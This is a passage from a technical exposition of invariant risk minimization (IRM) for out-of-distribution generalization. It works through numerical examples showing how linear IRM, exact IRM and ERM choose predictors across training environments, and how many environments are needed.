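The effect also occurs with non-binary features, because the derivation uses only the average squares and products of the variables. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* solves a regression problem in which the label and both features are angles. One feature copies the label with probability 0.75 in every environment, and the other copies it with a probability that varies across environments. This problem has the same four solutions, with 0.75 in place of a, and one of the non-invariant solutions again has lower training loss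 than the invariant one.

### How the errors cancel

The next table compares f₁ with the true average label when x₁ = 1. When x₁ = −1, the predictions and averages have the opposite sign, and the last column does not change. Each row's share of the data includes both cases.

| β | Digit and colour | Share of data | f₁ | Average label | Error | Share × f₁ × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | agree | 0.74 | 0.9557 | 0.9459 | +0.0098 | +0.0069 |
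| 0.2 | differ | 0.26 | 0.2943 | 0.3846 | −0.0903 | −0.0069 |
| 0.25 | agree | 0.70 | 0.9557 | 0.9286 | +0.0271 | +0.0182 |
| 0.25 | differ | 0.30 | 0.2943 | 0.5000 | −0.2057 | −0.0182 |
| 0.9 | agree | 0.18 | 0.9557 | 0.0000 | +0.9557 | +0.1644 |
| 0.9 | differ | 0.82 | 0.2943 | 0.9756 | −0.6813 | −0.1644 |

In both training environments, f₁ is miscalibrated at each of its values. It is slightly overconfident when the features agree and underconfident when they differ. The errors when the features differ, at 0.2943, are much larger, but they get less weight because the prediction is small and the case is rarer, so the weighted sum of the errors is zero.

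The same thing happens at β = 0.9, where the colour is usually wrong. When the features agree in this environment, the label is equally likely to be 1 or −1, but f₁ outputs 0.9557, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. The weighted errors still cancel, so f₁ would pass the linear check even with data from this environment.

Wald and colleagues plotted the difference between the linear check and calibration. An odd predictor on two bits has two free values, one for inputs whose features agree and one for those whose features differ. The linear check imposes one equation per environment, so the predictors that pass in a single environment form a curve. Calibration imposes a condition at each value the predictor takes, which leaves isolated points. The curves for the two training environments cross at all four of Bottou's solutions, but only a·x₁ and the zero predictor are calibrated in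 both environments.

Checking a few more well-chosen functions g would exclude f₁. Adding a constant function, which gives the classifier an intercept, makes no difference, because the error at each value t of an odd predictor is the negative of the error at −t. The function f² doesn't exclude f₁ either, for the same reason. The function f³ would exclude f₁, because it changes the relative weights of the two errors so that they no longer cancel.

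*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* argues that no finite set of test functions implies a meaningful invariance, because the equation each function produces contains an average that depends on the environment. But if a predictor has only k different outputs, k suitable test functions do force all k calibration errors to zero. The argument is stronger for a neural network, whose outputs can take any value in a range.

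### What the error costs in a new environment

All four odd solutions pass the check, so linear IRM selects the one with the lowest total training risk. The table gives the risks of this predictor and three others, computed using squared loss with a factor of ½. The last column gives the risks in the limit as β approaches 1, which is the worst case for ERM and linear IRM in this family of environments.

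| Predictor | β = 0.2 (training) | β = 0.25 (training) | β = 0.9 (new) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, about 0.692x₁ + 0.246x₂ | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 | 0.326 |
| Exact IRM, 0.8x₁ | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Linear IRM, f₁ | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 | 0.415 |
| Zero predictor | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Kamath and colleagues report a risk of 0.28 instead of 0.304 for ERM at β = 0.9. Their ERM predictor has a risk of 0.28 at β = 0.8, so this is probably a slip, and it does not change the order.

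Exact IRM has a slightly higher training risk than ERM, but its risk is the same in every environment. Linear IRM also has a higher training risk than ERM, and it does worse than ERM in the new environment because it gives more weight to colour.

The equation w₂(2aw₁ − 1) = 0 shows why. For the ERM predictor, the left-hand side is about 0.026. One way to make it zero is to lower the colour's weight from 0.246 to 0, which would raise the training risk considerably. The other is to lower the digit's weight from 0.692 to 0.625, which is a much smaller change. The colour's weight must then rise to 0.331 to satisfy the remaining equation.

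ERM, exact IRM and linear IRM all give the digit more weight than the colour, so they make the same yes/no predictions and are right 90% of the time in every environment. This is true of f₁ whenever it exists and α is below 0.1464, because its weight on x₁ is then at least as large as its weight on x₂. The failure affects the confidence of the predictions, and therefore the loss, but not the accuracy. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* also notes that an evaluation that reported only accuracy would miss the failure. A user who acts only on confident predictions would be badly misled.

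Linear IRM can do better than ERM even when it chooses f₁. Suppose α is still 0.1 but the training environments have β = 0.05 and β = 0.1, so that the colour is at least as reliable as the digit. ERM then follows the colour whenever the two features differ, and at β = 0.9 it is right only 10% of the time, with a risk of 0.72. Linear IRM still chooses f₁, which is right 90% of the time, with a risk of 0.38. Although f₁ is not the invariant predictor, it depends on the colour weakly enough that its sign still follows the digit.

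### Stronger penalties increase the reliance on colour

Kamath and colleagues used exact probabilities to follow IRMv1's solution from λ = 0 (ERM) to the limit of infinite λ (linear IRM). Because ordinary optimisers sometimes stopped at local minima, they found all the odd predictors where the objective's gradient is zero and took the best. The solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to f₁, putting more weight on colour as it does. Solving the same equations at a few values of λ gives the following results.

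| λ | Weight on x₂ | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.246 | 0.304 |
| 100 | 0.248 | 0.306 |
| 1,000 | 0.275 | 0.328 |
| 10,000 | 0.323 | 0.374 |
| ∞ (linear IRM) | 0.331 | 0.382 |

The solution moves slowly because the ERM predictor already nearly satisfies the constraint. Its derivatives in the two environments are about +0.0013 and −0.0013, so its total penalty, before multiplying by λ, is only about 0.0000035.

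In Example 1, increasing λ corrected a predictor that still used the spurious feature. Here a larger λ makes the problem worse, and the training objective doesn't reveal this because the penalty falls towards zero, as it should. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these flip rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

### Why more environments may not help

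*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* says that IRM's success depends on spurious correlations varying between the training environments and useful ones staying the same. Both conditions hold in the two-bit example. One might still suspect that two environments are too few, or that β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 are too similar.

Proposition 5 in Kamath et al. rules this out as the reason f₁ passes. For a fixed predictor, the probability of each combination of features and label is a linear function of β plus a constant. The derivative that IRMv1 penalises is an average over these combinations, so it also has the form F + βG, where F and G depend on the predictor but not on the environment. If F + βG is zero at two different values of β, then F and G are both zero, and the derivative is zero for every β. Any predictor that passes in two of these environments therefore passes in all of them. The argument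 holds for both squared and logistic loss.

The proposition also states that two environments are enough for exact IRM to rule out every predictor except a·x₁ and the zero predictor. With either method, adding more environments rules out no further predictors, so linear IRM admits non-invariant predictors because of its constraint rather than a shortage of environments.

Additional environments can still change which of the passing predictors has the lowest total risk. A passing predictor has risk ½(1 − E[fY]), which is 0.18 for 0.8x₁ and 0.25 − 0.165b for f₁. So f₁ has the lower risk when β is below about 0.288, and adding environments in that range, however many, never makes 0.8x₁ preferable to f₁.

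Because these risks change linearly with β, the average β over the training environments determines which predictor has the lowest total risk. In a third environment with β = 0.4, 0.8x₁ has lower risk than f₁, but the average is then 0.283, so f₁ still has the lower total. If the average were above about 0.712, f₂, which treats colour as evidence for the opposite label, would have the lowest total. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) describes the general rule that linear IRM and IRMv1 select the additional predictors when these have lower training loss than the invariant one.

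### The same failure with logistic loss

Most classifiers use logistic loss, for which calibration takes a different form. A prediction t then stands for a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−t)) that the label is 1, and calibration requires E[Y | f = t] to equal tanh(t/2), the average label that this probability implies. The linear check again needs only a weighted sum of the errors to be zero:

E[f·(tanh(f/2) − Y)] = 0.

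Kamath and colleagues give an example with α = 0.05 and training environments at β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. Exact IRM yields the predictor 2.944x₁, which corresponds to a 95% probability that the label matches the digit. Linear IRM yields a predictor whose output has magnitude 4.985 when the digit and colour agree and 0.904 when they differ, which correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 71.2% that the label matches the digit.

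| β | Digit and colour | Linear IRM's probability that the digit is right (%) | True probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | agree | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| 0.1 | differ | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| 0.2 | agree | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | differ | 71.2 | 82.6 |

The errors change direction between the environments but cancel within each one. At β = 0.9, linear IRM again has the highest logistic loss of the three predictors, about 0.52, compared with 0.44 for ERM and 0.20 for exact IRM, although all three still follow the digit.

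With α = 0.05, the non-invariant predictor has lower loss than the invariant one when β is below 0.25. Kamath and colleagues observed similar failures for α below about 0.077, a narrower range than for squared loss.

### Why Colored MNIST did not expose the problem

The original Colored MNIST corresponds to α = 0.25 and training environments with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. Here a = 0.5, so f₁ and f₂ would need a weight of 1/(2a) = 1 on the digit. That is twice the best weight for the digit alone, and it makes the predictions too large for any real colour weight w₂ to correct. The only odd predictors that pass are therefore 0.5x₁ and the zero predictor.

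Linear IRM therefore chooses 0.5x₁, as exact IRM does, and this predictor has a risk of 0.375 in every environment. ERM's risk at β = 0.9 is 0.985, almost twice that of the zero predictor.

Linear IRM's success here might suggest that it is safe whenever α lies between 0.1464 and 0.8536. But those cut-offs apply only to odd predictors. A general predictor on two bits has the form

f = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + d·x₁x₂.

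The additional part, c + d·x₁x₂, does not change when both features change sign. By symmetry it adds nothing to E[fY], but it adds c² + d² + 2abcd to E[f²]. The conditions for passing in two environments become

w₁² + w₂² − aw₁ + c² + d² = 0 and w₂(2aw₁ − 1) + 2acd = 0.

Two equations in four unknowns generally leave a whole family of solutions, and many of them use the colour.

For example, let α = 0.15, just above Bottou's cut-off, and keep β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. The predictor below passes the check in both environments, up to rounding.

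| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 0.924 | 0.554 |
| x₁ = −1 | −0.554 | −0.628 |

This predictor has a total training risk of 0.473, compared with 0.510 for the invariant predictor 0.7x₁, so linear IRM selects it over 0.7x₁. At β = 0.9 its risk is 0.31, while the risk of 0.7x₁ is still 0.255. The loss is smaller than in the main example, and ERM does worse here, with a risk of 0.475. But linear IRM again fails to find the invariant predictor, this time at a noise level where no odd counterexample exists.

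Minimising the total risk over all passing predictors, odd or not, gives a condition for when the linear check is enough. Let b̄ be the average of 1 − 2β over the training environments. Linear IRM chooses a·x₁ exactly when

|b̄| ≤ |2a² − 1| / |a|.

In the main example, with α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.35, so the average β must be between 0.325 and 0.675 for linear IRM to ignore the colour completely. This range is narrower than the one that the comparison with f₁ and f₂ alone gives. With β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, b̄ is 0.55, and f₁ remains the best passing predictor.

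For α between 0.25 and 0.75, the right-hand side is at least 1 (at α = 0.5 the digit carries no information and a·x₁ is the zero predictor). Since b̄ is always between −1 and 1, linear IRM then succeeds however reliable the colour is. Colored MNIST, with α = 0.25, is at the edge of this range. With less label noise, the digit would be more reliable, but linear IRM can fail if the colour is reliable enough in training.

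## Where exact IRM can choose the wrong predictor

Exact IRM rejects the miscalibrated predictors that pass the linear check. But when several predictors are invariant, it selects the one with the lowest total training risk, which may do worse than the others in new environments. Kamath and colleagues built an example where this happens even with unlimited data and training environments that reveal every true invariance.

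### A choice between two invariant predictors

In the example, the label Y is −1 or 1, and the independent features x₁ and x₂ each take the value −1, 0 or 1. Each environment has a number θ between −1/6 and 1/3, which changes how often x₂ is zero but does not affect x₁.

| Value | Probability for x₁ | Probability for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 − θ |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 + 2θ |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 − θ |

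The average label is

E[Y | x₁, x₂] = 0.3(x₁ + x₂) + g(x₁, x₂),

where g is a correction that also depends on θ:

| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | θ(θ + 2/3) | −θ(2/3 − 2θ) | 3θ² |
| x₁ = 0 | −θ(2/3 − 2θ) | 0 | θ(2/3 − 2θ) |
| x₁ = 1 | −3θ² | θ(2/3 − 2θ) | −θ(θ + 2/3) |

The correction averages to zero over x₂ for any fixed x₁, and over x₁ for any fixed x₂. For instance, when x₁ = 0, the corrections at x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 1 are equal and opposite, and the two values of x₂ are equally likely. So E[Y | x₁] = 0.3x₁ and E[Y | x₂] = 0.3x₂ in every environment, which makes both 0.3x₁ and 0.3x₂ invariant under squared loss.

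Using both features does not give an invariant predictor, because g changes with θ. Without g, the predictor 0.3(x₁ + x₂) would also be invariant. IRM would choose it, and that would be fine because its risk would never exceed that of 0.3x₁.

According to Proposition 6 in Kamath et al., almost any two different environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors, and none of these predictors uses both features. The proof uses a computer to enumerate the 511 non-empty groups of the nine possible inputs. In 37 of them, the average label does not depend on θ. The average is nonzero in only six of those 37: x₁ = 1, x₁ = −1, x₁ ∈ {−1, 0}, x₁ ∈ {0, 1}, x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Every x₁ group overlaps every x₂ group, so one representation cannot contain both kinds. The best predictor using x₁ is 0.3x₁ and the best using x₂ is 0.3x₂, so IRM always picks one of these two.

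### Which one IRM picks

As in the two-bit environments, an invariant predictor f has risk ½(1 − E[f²]). For 0.3x₁, the average of x₁² is 2/3, so the risk is 0.47 in every environment. For 0.3x₂, the average of x₂² is 2/3 − 2θ, so the risk is

0.5 − 0.045(2/3 − 2θ) = 0.47 + 0.09θ.

IRM therefore picks 0.3x₂ whenever the average θ over the training environments is below zero. But when θ is near 1/3, x₂ is almost always 0, and so is the prediction. As θ approaches 1/3, the risk of 0.3x₂ approaches 0.5, the risk of always predicting zero.

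The next table uses training environments with θ = −0.1 and θ = −0.05. ERM here means the best function of both features on equal amounts of data from each environment.

| Predictor | θ = −0.1 (training) | θ = −0.05 (training) | θ = 0.3 (new) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3x₁ | 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| 0.3x₂, chosen by exact IRM | 0.461 | 0.466 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| ERM | 0.429 | 0.435 | 0.469 | 0.471 |

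The differences in risk are small because both features are weak, but IRM's predictor has a higher risk than ERM's in every environment of the family. ERM's worst-case risk is almost as low as that of the best invariant predictor.

### Why an invariant predictor's risk can change

Invariance fixes E[Y | φ(X)], the average label for each value of the features, but not how often each value occurs. In the example, the label has variance 0.91 when x₂ is −1 or 1, and 1 when x₂ is 0. An environment where x₂ is 0 more often has more inputs for which x₂ does not help predict the label. The predictor 0.3x₂ is still calibrated in that environment, since 0 is the correct average label for those inputs.

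The two-bit environments did not show this effect because their stable feature was always equally informative, so 0.8x₁ has risk 0.18 whether x₁ is 1 or −1. The risk is also constant in regression if the label is a function of the causes plus independent noise of fixed variance, as Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. Requiring the whole distribution of Y given the features to match would not fix the three-valued example, because the average of a label that is −1 or 1 already determines its distribution.

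Exact IRM can choose the wrong predictor when the ranking of the invariant predictors by risk changes between environments. A change in risk doesn't cause this if the same invariant predictor is best in every environment. In Example 1, the causal rule's risk differs between the training environments, but it is lower than the zero predictor's in both.

This failure requires the correction g to cancel exactly. Faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference, excludes such coincidences by requiring every independence in the data to follow from the causal graph. Kühne and colleagues show that under faithfulness, if the environment does not directly affect Y and there are no hidden variables, one invariant set of variables has the lowest risk of all invariant sets in every environment. No set has this property in the three-valued example, so at least one of the conditions fails there. The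 example therefore proves that exact IRM has no general guarantee, but it is much weaker evidence about how often exact IRM chooses the wrong predictor.

Choosing by training loss can also fail for other kinds of stable predictor, even in ordinary causal models. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies predictors that use the effect of setting certain variables by intervention, and so stay the same when the mechanisms behind those variables change. These predictors need not be invariant in IRM's sense. Using all the stable variables can give a higher worst-case risk than using only some. In a small example by Kühne and colleagues, one such predictor has a mean squared error of 1/4 in training and 3/4 in its worst environment, while always predicting zero gives 2/3 in both.

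Liu and colleagues propose estimating the worst-case risk directly by searching over the ways the changeable variables could depend on their causes. In data on Alzheimer's patients, this estimate tracked the largest error across patient groups, while the validation loss did not. The method needs a causal graph and training environments that show which mechanisms can change, so it requires considerably more assumptions than IRM.

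### Requiring the joint distribution to match

A stricter constraint, requiring the joint distribution of Y and φ(X) to be the same in every environment, would remove the problem. The risk of any predictor built on φ depends only on that distribution, so the risk would also be the same in every environment. In the three-valued example, this constraint rules out x₂ and leaves 0.3x₁ as the best choice.

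Joint invariance is too strict a constraint for many other problems. Suppose E[Y | x₁] = 0.8x₁ in two environments, but x₁ is 1 for 50% of the inputs in the first and 70% in the second. The label is then 1 for 50% of the inputs in the first and 66% in the second. The predictor 0.8x₁ is calibrated and has risk 0.18 in both environments, so there is no reason to reject it. Joint invariance nevertheless excludes it and every other predictor, even one built on a constant representation, because the distribution of Y differs between the environments.

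Equal label frequencies do not always help. If x₂ were the only feature in the three-valued example, joint invariance would allow only a constant predictor, even though predicting 0.3x₂ has lower risk than predicting zero at every allowed θ. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about the possible environments.

Some methods for adapting models to new data match only the distribution of φ(X) and ignore the label. This matching is possible even when label frequencies change, but it then forces errors. Suppose cows make up 50% of the pictures in one country and 80% in another. If the features have the same distribution in both, a classifier that uses them outputs "cow" equally often in both, so one that makes no errors in the first country mislabels at least 30% of the pictures in the second. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain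 Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind on the combined error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes the approach as "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

IRM's constraint can also exclude predictors with much lower worst-case error than any it allows. Kühne and colleagues give an example in which Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The feature x₁ always equals Y when a second feature, x₂, is 0, and differs from Y with probability p when x₂ is 1. If the way x₂ depends on Y can change freely between environments, only constant predictors are invariant, and the best of them has a mean squared error of 0.25. But x₁ differs from Y at most a fraction p of the time in every environment. With p = 0.1, predicting 0.9 when x₁ = 1 and 0.1 when x₁ = 0 therefore keeps the error at or below 0.09.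 IRM excludes this predictor because the exact reliability of x₁ varies between environments, so the predictor is not invariant.

### When the spurious features add no information

In the main examples so far, the spurious feature carried information about the label that the stable one lacked. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study the opposite case, which they call fully informative invariant features. In this case, the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what these features provide. The labels may still contain errors, as long as the errors are unrelated to the input.

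They argue that most datasets labelled by people are of this kind, because a person who labels a picture "cow" looks at the animal, not the grass. An exception would be a picture so blurred that the person has to guess from the background.

IRM's constraint has no effect when the invariant features are fully informative. In that case, E[Y | X] equals the conditional expectation given those features alone, which is the same in every environment. The whole input, including the background, is therefore an invariant representation. The predictor that minimises ERM's objective already satisfies IRM's constraint, so it is also a solution to exact IRM.

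This would be harmless if the training data determined that predictor everywhere, but they determine it only for inputs that occur in training. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the problem with two features that are 0 or 1 in the training environments. The label always equals the first, x_inv. The second, x_spu, agrees with x_inv with a probability that varies between environments but is always above one half. Consider classifiers that predict 1 when

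w_inv·x_inv + w_spu·x_spu ≥ ½(w_inv + w_spu).

Whenever w_inv is larger than |w_spu|, x_inv determines the prediction for all four possible inputs, and the classifier makes no training errors. Every such classifier is therefore optimal in every environment and counts as invariant when the loss is the error rate. Even infinitely many training environments of this kind would not eliminate any of them.

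These classifiers behave differently once x_spu takes new values. With w_inv = 1 and w_spu = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. An input with x_inv = 0 and x_spu = 2 scores 1, so the classifier wrongly predicts 1. Only a classifier with w_spu = 0 avoids such errors for every possible value of x_spu. Gradient descent tends towards that classifier in this example, but very slowly, and Ahuja and colleagues note that this does not solve the problem in general.

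The original Colored MNIST avoids this difficulty because its labels are noisy and the colour depends on those noisy labels. In covariate-shift Colored MNIST, another version, the colour gives no information about the label beyond what the digit gives. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) reports test accuracies of 61.5% for IRM and 60.3% for ERM on this version, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

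### Overlapping supports

Whether the extra classifiers matter depends on the support of the features, the set of values that occur with positive probability. Ahuja and colleagues analyse linear classification with fully informative invariant features. They assume that in training both the invariant and spurious features are bounded, and that a gap in the invariant features separates the two classes, apart from random label errors.

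| Inputs in new environments | Result |
|---|---|
| Invariant features can take new values | No algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error |
| Invariant features stay within their training support, but spurious features can take new values | ERM and IRM both fail |
| Only combinations of features that occurred in training | ERM and IRM both succeed |

The first result holds because several boundaries fit through the gap, and each could have produced the same training data. An algorithm has to pick one, and inputs from a new environment can fall where that boundary and the true one give different labels. Linear regression does not have this problem, because numerical labels fix the slope of the line, which also applies outside the training range. A class label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on.

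In the third case, a classifier can rely on spurious features and still make no avoidable errors. For the cow pictures, this would require the training data to contain cows on sand, however rarely. With such pictures and unlimited data, ERM alone would be enough. If new backgrounds lie outside the training support, IRM's constraint does not remove the background, so Ahuja and colleagues add a penalty on the information the representation retains.

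## How many training environments are needed

A predictor can be invariant over the training environments without being invariant over new ones. With a single training environment, every representation satisfies IRM's constraint, because some classifier on top of it is always optimal in that environment. Each additional environment can rule out more representations. Two were enough in the two-bit example, but a problem with many spurious features can need far more.

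### A guarantee for linear problems

In Theorem 9, Arjovsky and colleagues give a number of training environments that is sufficient for linear problems. They assume that the label is a linear function of some stable variables, Z₁, plus mean-zero noise independent of Z₁. Other variables, Z₂, may correlate with Z₁ and with the noise in any way, and these correlations may change between environments. The model's d inputs are linear mixtures of Z₁ and Z₂, and some linear map can recover Z₁ from them.

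The theorem concerns a linear representation of rank r, meaning one that keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. Suppose that one linear classifier on top of it is optimal in every training environment. The resulting predictor is then invariant in all possible environments, provided that the training environments number more than

d − r + d/r

and lie in what the paper calls linear general position.

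General position means that the environments differ in enough ways. At any linear predictor v, each environment has a risk gradient, a list of d numbers giving the rate at which the risk changes with each weight. The assumption requires these gradients to span more than d − r dimensions at every v except the stable rule, which predicts from Z₁ alone.

The proof uses the fact that if a classifier is optimal on top of a representation, the representation maps the risk gradient to zero. A representation of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero. If the gradients from the training environments span more than d − r dimensions, the representation cannot map them all to zero, so v cannot be optimal on top of it in every environment, which leaves only the stable rule.

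The number d − r + d/r comes from counting equations. The gradients of m environments form the rows of an m-by-d matrix. For the rows to span only d − r dimensions, the entries must satisfy r(m − d + r) independent equations, and the predictor v has only d weights to adjust. When m exceeds d − r + d/r, there are more equations than weights, so for a typical set of environments no v satisfies them all.

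With 20 inputs, for example, a representation of rank 1 needs at least 40 environments and one of rank 10 needs at least 13. Yet IRMv1 did well with only three environments in the 2019 paper's synthetic experiments, which also had 20 inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and suggest that in many problems the conditional expectations can match across even two environments only if the representation extracts the causal variables.

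*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) also objects that IRM's objective does not control the rank of the representation it finds, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the solution of the training problem. The theorem gives no lower bound on the number of environments needed either, so what happens with fewer environments remains open.

### Why the theorem does not exclude f₁

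Theorem 9 does not cover the two-bit environments, whose noise is not additive. They also violate general position, and adding environments does not help.

Take the main example, with α = 0.1, and the non-invariant predictor f₁ = 0.625x₁ + 0.331x₂ that passes the linear check. Its risk gradients are:

| β | Gradient for the weight on x₁ | Gradient for the weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.016 | 0.031 |
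| 0.25 | −0.043 | 0.081 |
| 0.9 | −0.387 | 0.731 |

Every row is a multiple of (−0.529, 1), which is orthogonal to f₁'s weights. Passing the linear check means that the gradient is orthogonal to the predictor, and in two dimensions only one line is orthogonal to f₁, so the gradients span one dimension for any number of environments. With d = 2 and r = 1, general position requires them to span two dimensions.

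This is consistent with Theorem 10 of the 2019 paper, under which violations of general position have measure zero. If one drew the second moments (the average squares and products of the inputs) of enough environments at random from a continuous distribution, a violation would have probability zero. But the two-bit environments differ only in β, so they form a curve in the space of all possible second moments, and the whole curve can lie in the measure-zero set where general position fails.

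Linear IRM can succeed even when the assumption is violated. In Example 1, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the training environments differ only in σ². The risk gradient at the predictor 2X₁ is (σ², 0), so the gradients again span one dimension no matter how many values of σ² are included. Linear IRM still finds the causal rule from two environments because 2X₁ fails the scalar check in both.

### A Gaussian model

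To find out what happens with too few environments, Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed a classification problem in which everything has an explicit formula. The label y is 1 or −1, with fixed probabilities. Given the label, the features are Gaussian:

- The stable features z_c have mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment.
- The d_s spurious features z_s have mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the environment e.

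All the features are independent given the label. The model receives an input x from which one can, in principle, recover both z_c and z_s. In the linear case, x is a linear mixture of z_c and z_s. Each environment provides unlimited data.

Their Theorem 5.1 gives a threshold for linear representations. If the number of environments m is greater than d_s, then under conditions they call mild, every representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and has a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features. If m is at most d_s and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint while using spurious features, and the resulting predictor has lower risk than the best predictor based on z_c, so IRM prefers a predictor that uses spurious features.

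The second half of the theorem uses the log-odds formula for Gaussian features. If a Gaussian feature u has mean y·k and variance s² given the label y, and the two labels are equally likely, then the log-odds that y = 1 are 2uk/s², so the classifier depends only on the ratio of the mean to the variance. A spurious feature's distribution can therefore change between environments without changing the classifier, as long as its mean and variance change in proportion.

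With at least as many spurious features as environments, one can construct such a feature. Choose a direction p of length 1 such that

p·μ_e = κσ_e² in every training environment,

with the same constant κ throughout. This is one linear equation per environment, so a solution exists when the means are linearly independent. The feature u = p·z_s then has mean y·κσ_e² and variance σ_e², and its log-odds are 2κu everywhere.

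A small numerical example has two spurious features, two training environments and equally likely labels. The spurious means μ_e are (1, 0.5) in the first environment and (0, 2.5) in the second, and the variances are 1 and 2. The direction p = (0.6, 0.8) gives p·μ_e = 1 and 2 respectively, so κ = 1. A stable feature with mean 0.5y and variance 1 contributes log-odds of z_c, so the combined log-odds are z_c + 2u in both environments. The next table shows the effect of reversing the correlation between the spurious features and the label.

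| Features used | Accuracy in environment 1 (%) | Accuracy in environment 2 (%) | Environment 1 with μ_e reversed (%) | Environment 2 with μ_e reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_c | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| z_c and u | 86.8 | 93.3 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| u | 84.1 | 92.1 | 15.9 | 7.9 |

Here 2κu gives the true log-odds in both training environments, so the predictor is calibrated and no nonlinear function of its output would improve it. Exact IRM therefore accepts it too, whereas f₁ passes only because the linear check is weak. A stricter constraint on the classifier would not rule out this predictor, but more varied environments could.

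The last row of the table illustrates Theorem 5.3, which concerns predictors that ignore the stable features. With equally likely labels, such a predictor has a lower error rate than the best stable one in every environment where κσ_e is greater than ‖μ_c‖/σ_c. In the example, κσ_e takes the values 1 and 1.41, and ‖μ_c‖/σ_c is 0.5. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran simulations with randomly drawn means to see how often the condition holds. With spurious variances of 1, it held until the number of environments reached roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of stable ones. With 100 spurious features and 10 stable ones, that would be about 90 environments.

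### The exact threshold

Theorem 5.1 puts the threshold at d_s + 1 environments, but this is sometimes one too few. Suppose that there is one stable feature, with mean y and variance 1, and one spurious feature. The spurious feature has mean y and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2y and variance 3 in the second. Two environments are more than one spurious feature, so IRM should succeed. Consider, however, the single feature

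φ = 1.207z_c + 0.5z_s.

Given the label y, φ has mean 1.707y and variance 1.707 in the first environment, and mean 2.207y and variance 2.207 in the second. The log-odds of the label are 2φ in both, so φ satisfies IRM's constraint. Its error rates are 9.6% and 6.9%, compared with 15.9% for the stable feature alone, so IRM selects φ. If the spurious feature's mean in the second environment changed sign, φ's error rate there would be 44%.

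The theorem's proof does not cover the case of exactly d_s + 1 environments. It requires a certain ratio of variances and means to differ between environments, and in this case the ratio is always the same.

One more environment is enough in general. For a feature with weights p on z_s, IRM's constraint reduces to p·μ_e = sσ_e² + t, where s and t do not depend on the environment. The construction in the previous section had t = 0, but mixing stable and spurious features in one output allows other values. The unknowns are s, t and the d_s entries of p. With d_s + 2 sufficiently varied environments, the only solution is zero, so the representation must ignore z_s. The extra environment makes little practical difference because the required number still grows linearly with the number of spurious features.

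Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested their threshold by training on data with three stable and six spurious features. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using only the stable features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their correlations did not change. With up to six environments, IRM performed much like ERM and failed when the correlations reversed. With seven or more, it performed much more like the best stable predictor. This is consistent with the example above, because with d_s + 1 environments a predictor like the one in that example exists only for some means and variances, and training may not find it even when it exists.

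Optimisation both hurt and helped IRM. Training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned. In a few cases, IRM found the stable solution with only six environments. A suggested explanation is that with six environments the misleading solution is a single point, which the optimiser can easily miss.

ERM has no comparable threshold, since it uses only the pooled data. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows this for two binary features like those in the two-bit environments. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights follows the spurious feature whenever that feature's average correlation with the label across the training environments is higher than the stable feature's. The number of environments affects this only by changing the average.

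Li also distinguishes learning the spurious rule from being harmed by it. If the stable feature has a correlation of 0.55 with the label and the spurious feature's correlation averages 0.80, ERM follows the spurious feature. In a new environment where the spurious correlation is 0.70, ERM's error rate is 15%, better than the stable rule's 22.5%. If the spurious correlation is −0.30 instead, ERM's error rate rises to 65%.

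### Nonlinear representations

Counting equations no longer works when the representation can be any function. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to formulate a nonlinear version of general position, in which each environment would remove one degree of freedom, but could not prove that it typically holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues use Theorem 6.1 to argue that the idea itself is wrong. They construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in the training environments but behaves like ERM in environments that differ enough from them.

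The construction uses the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians. With d_s spurious features of variance 1, almost all inputs lie at a distance of about √d_s from their mean. One can therefore draw a ball around μ_e and another around −μ_e for each training environment, with a radius slightly larger than √d_s, and these balls will contain nearly all the training data. The representation then follows a simple rule:

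1. If z_s is inside one of the balls, output z_c and replace the spurious features with zeros.
2. If z_s is outside all of them, output both z_c and z_s.

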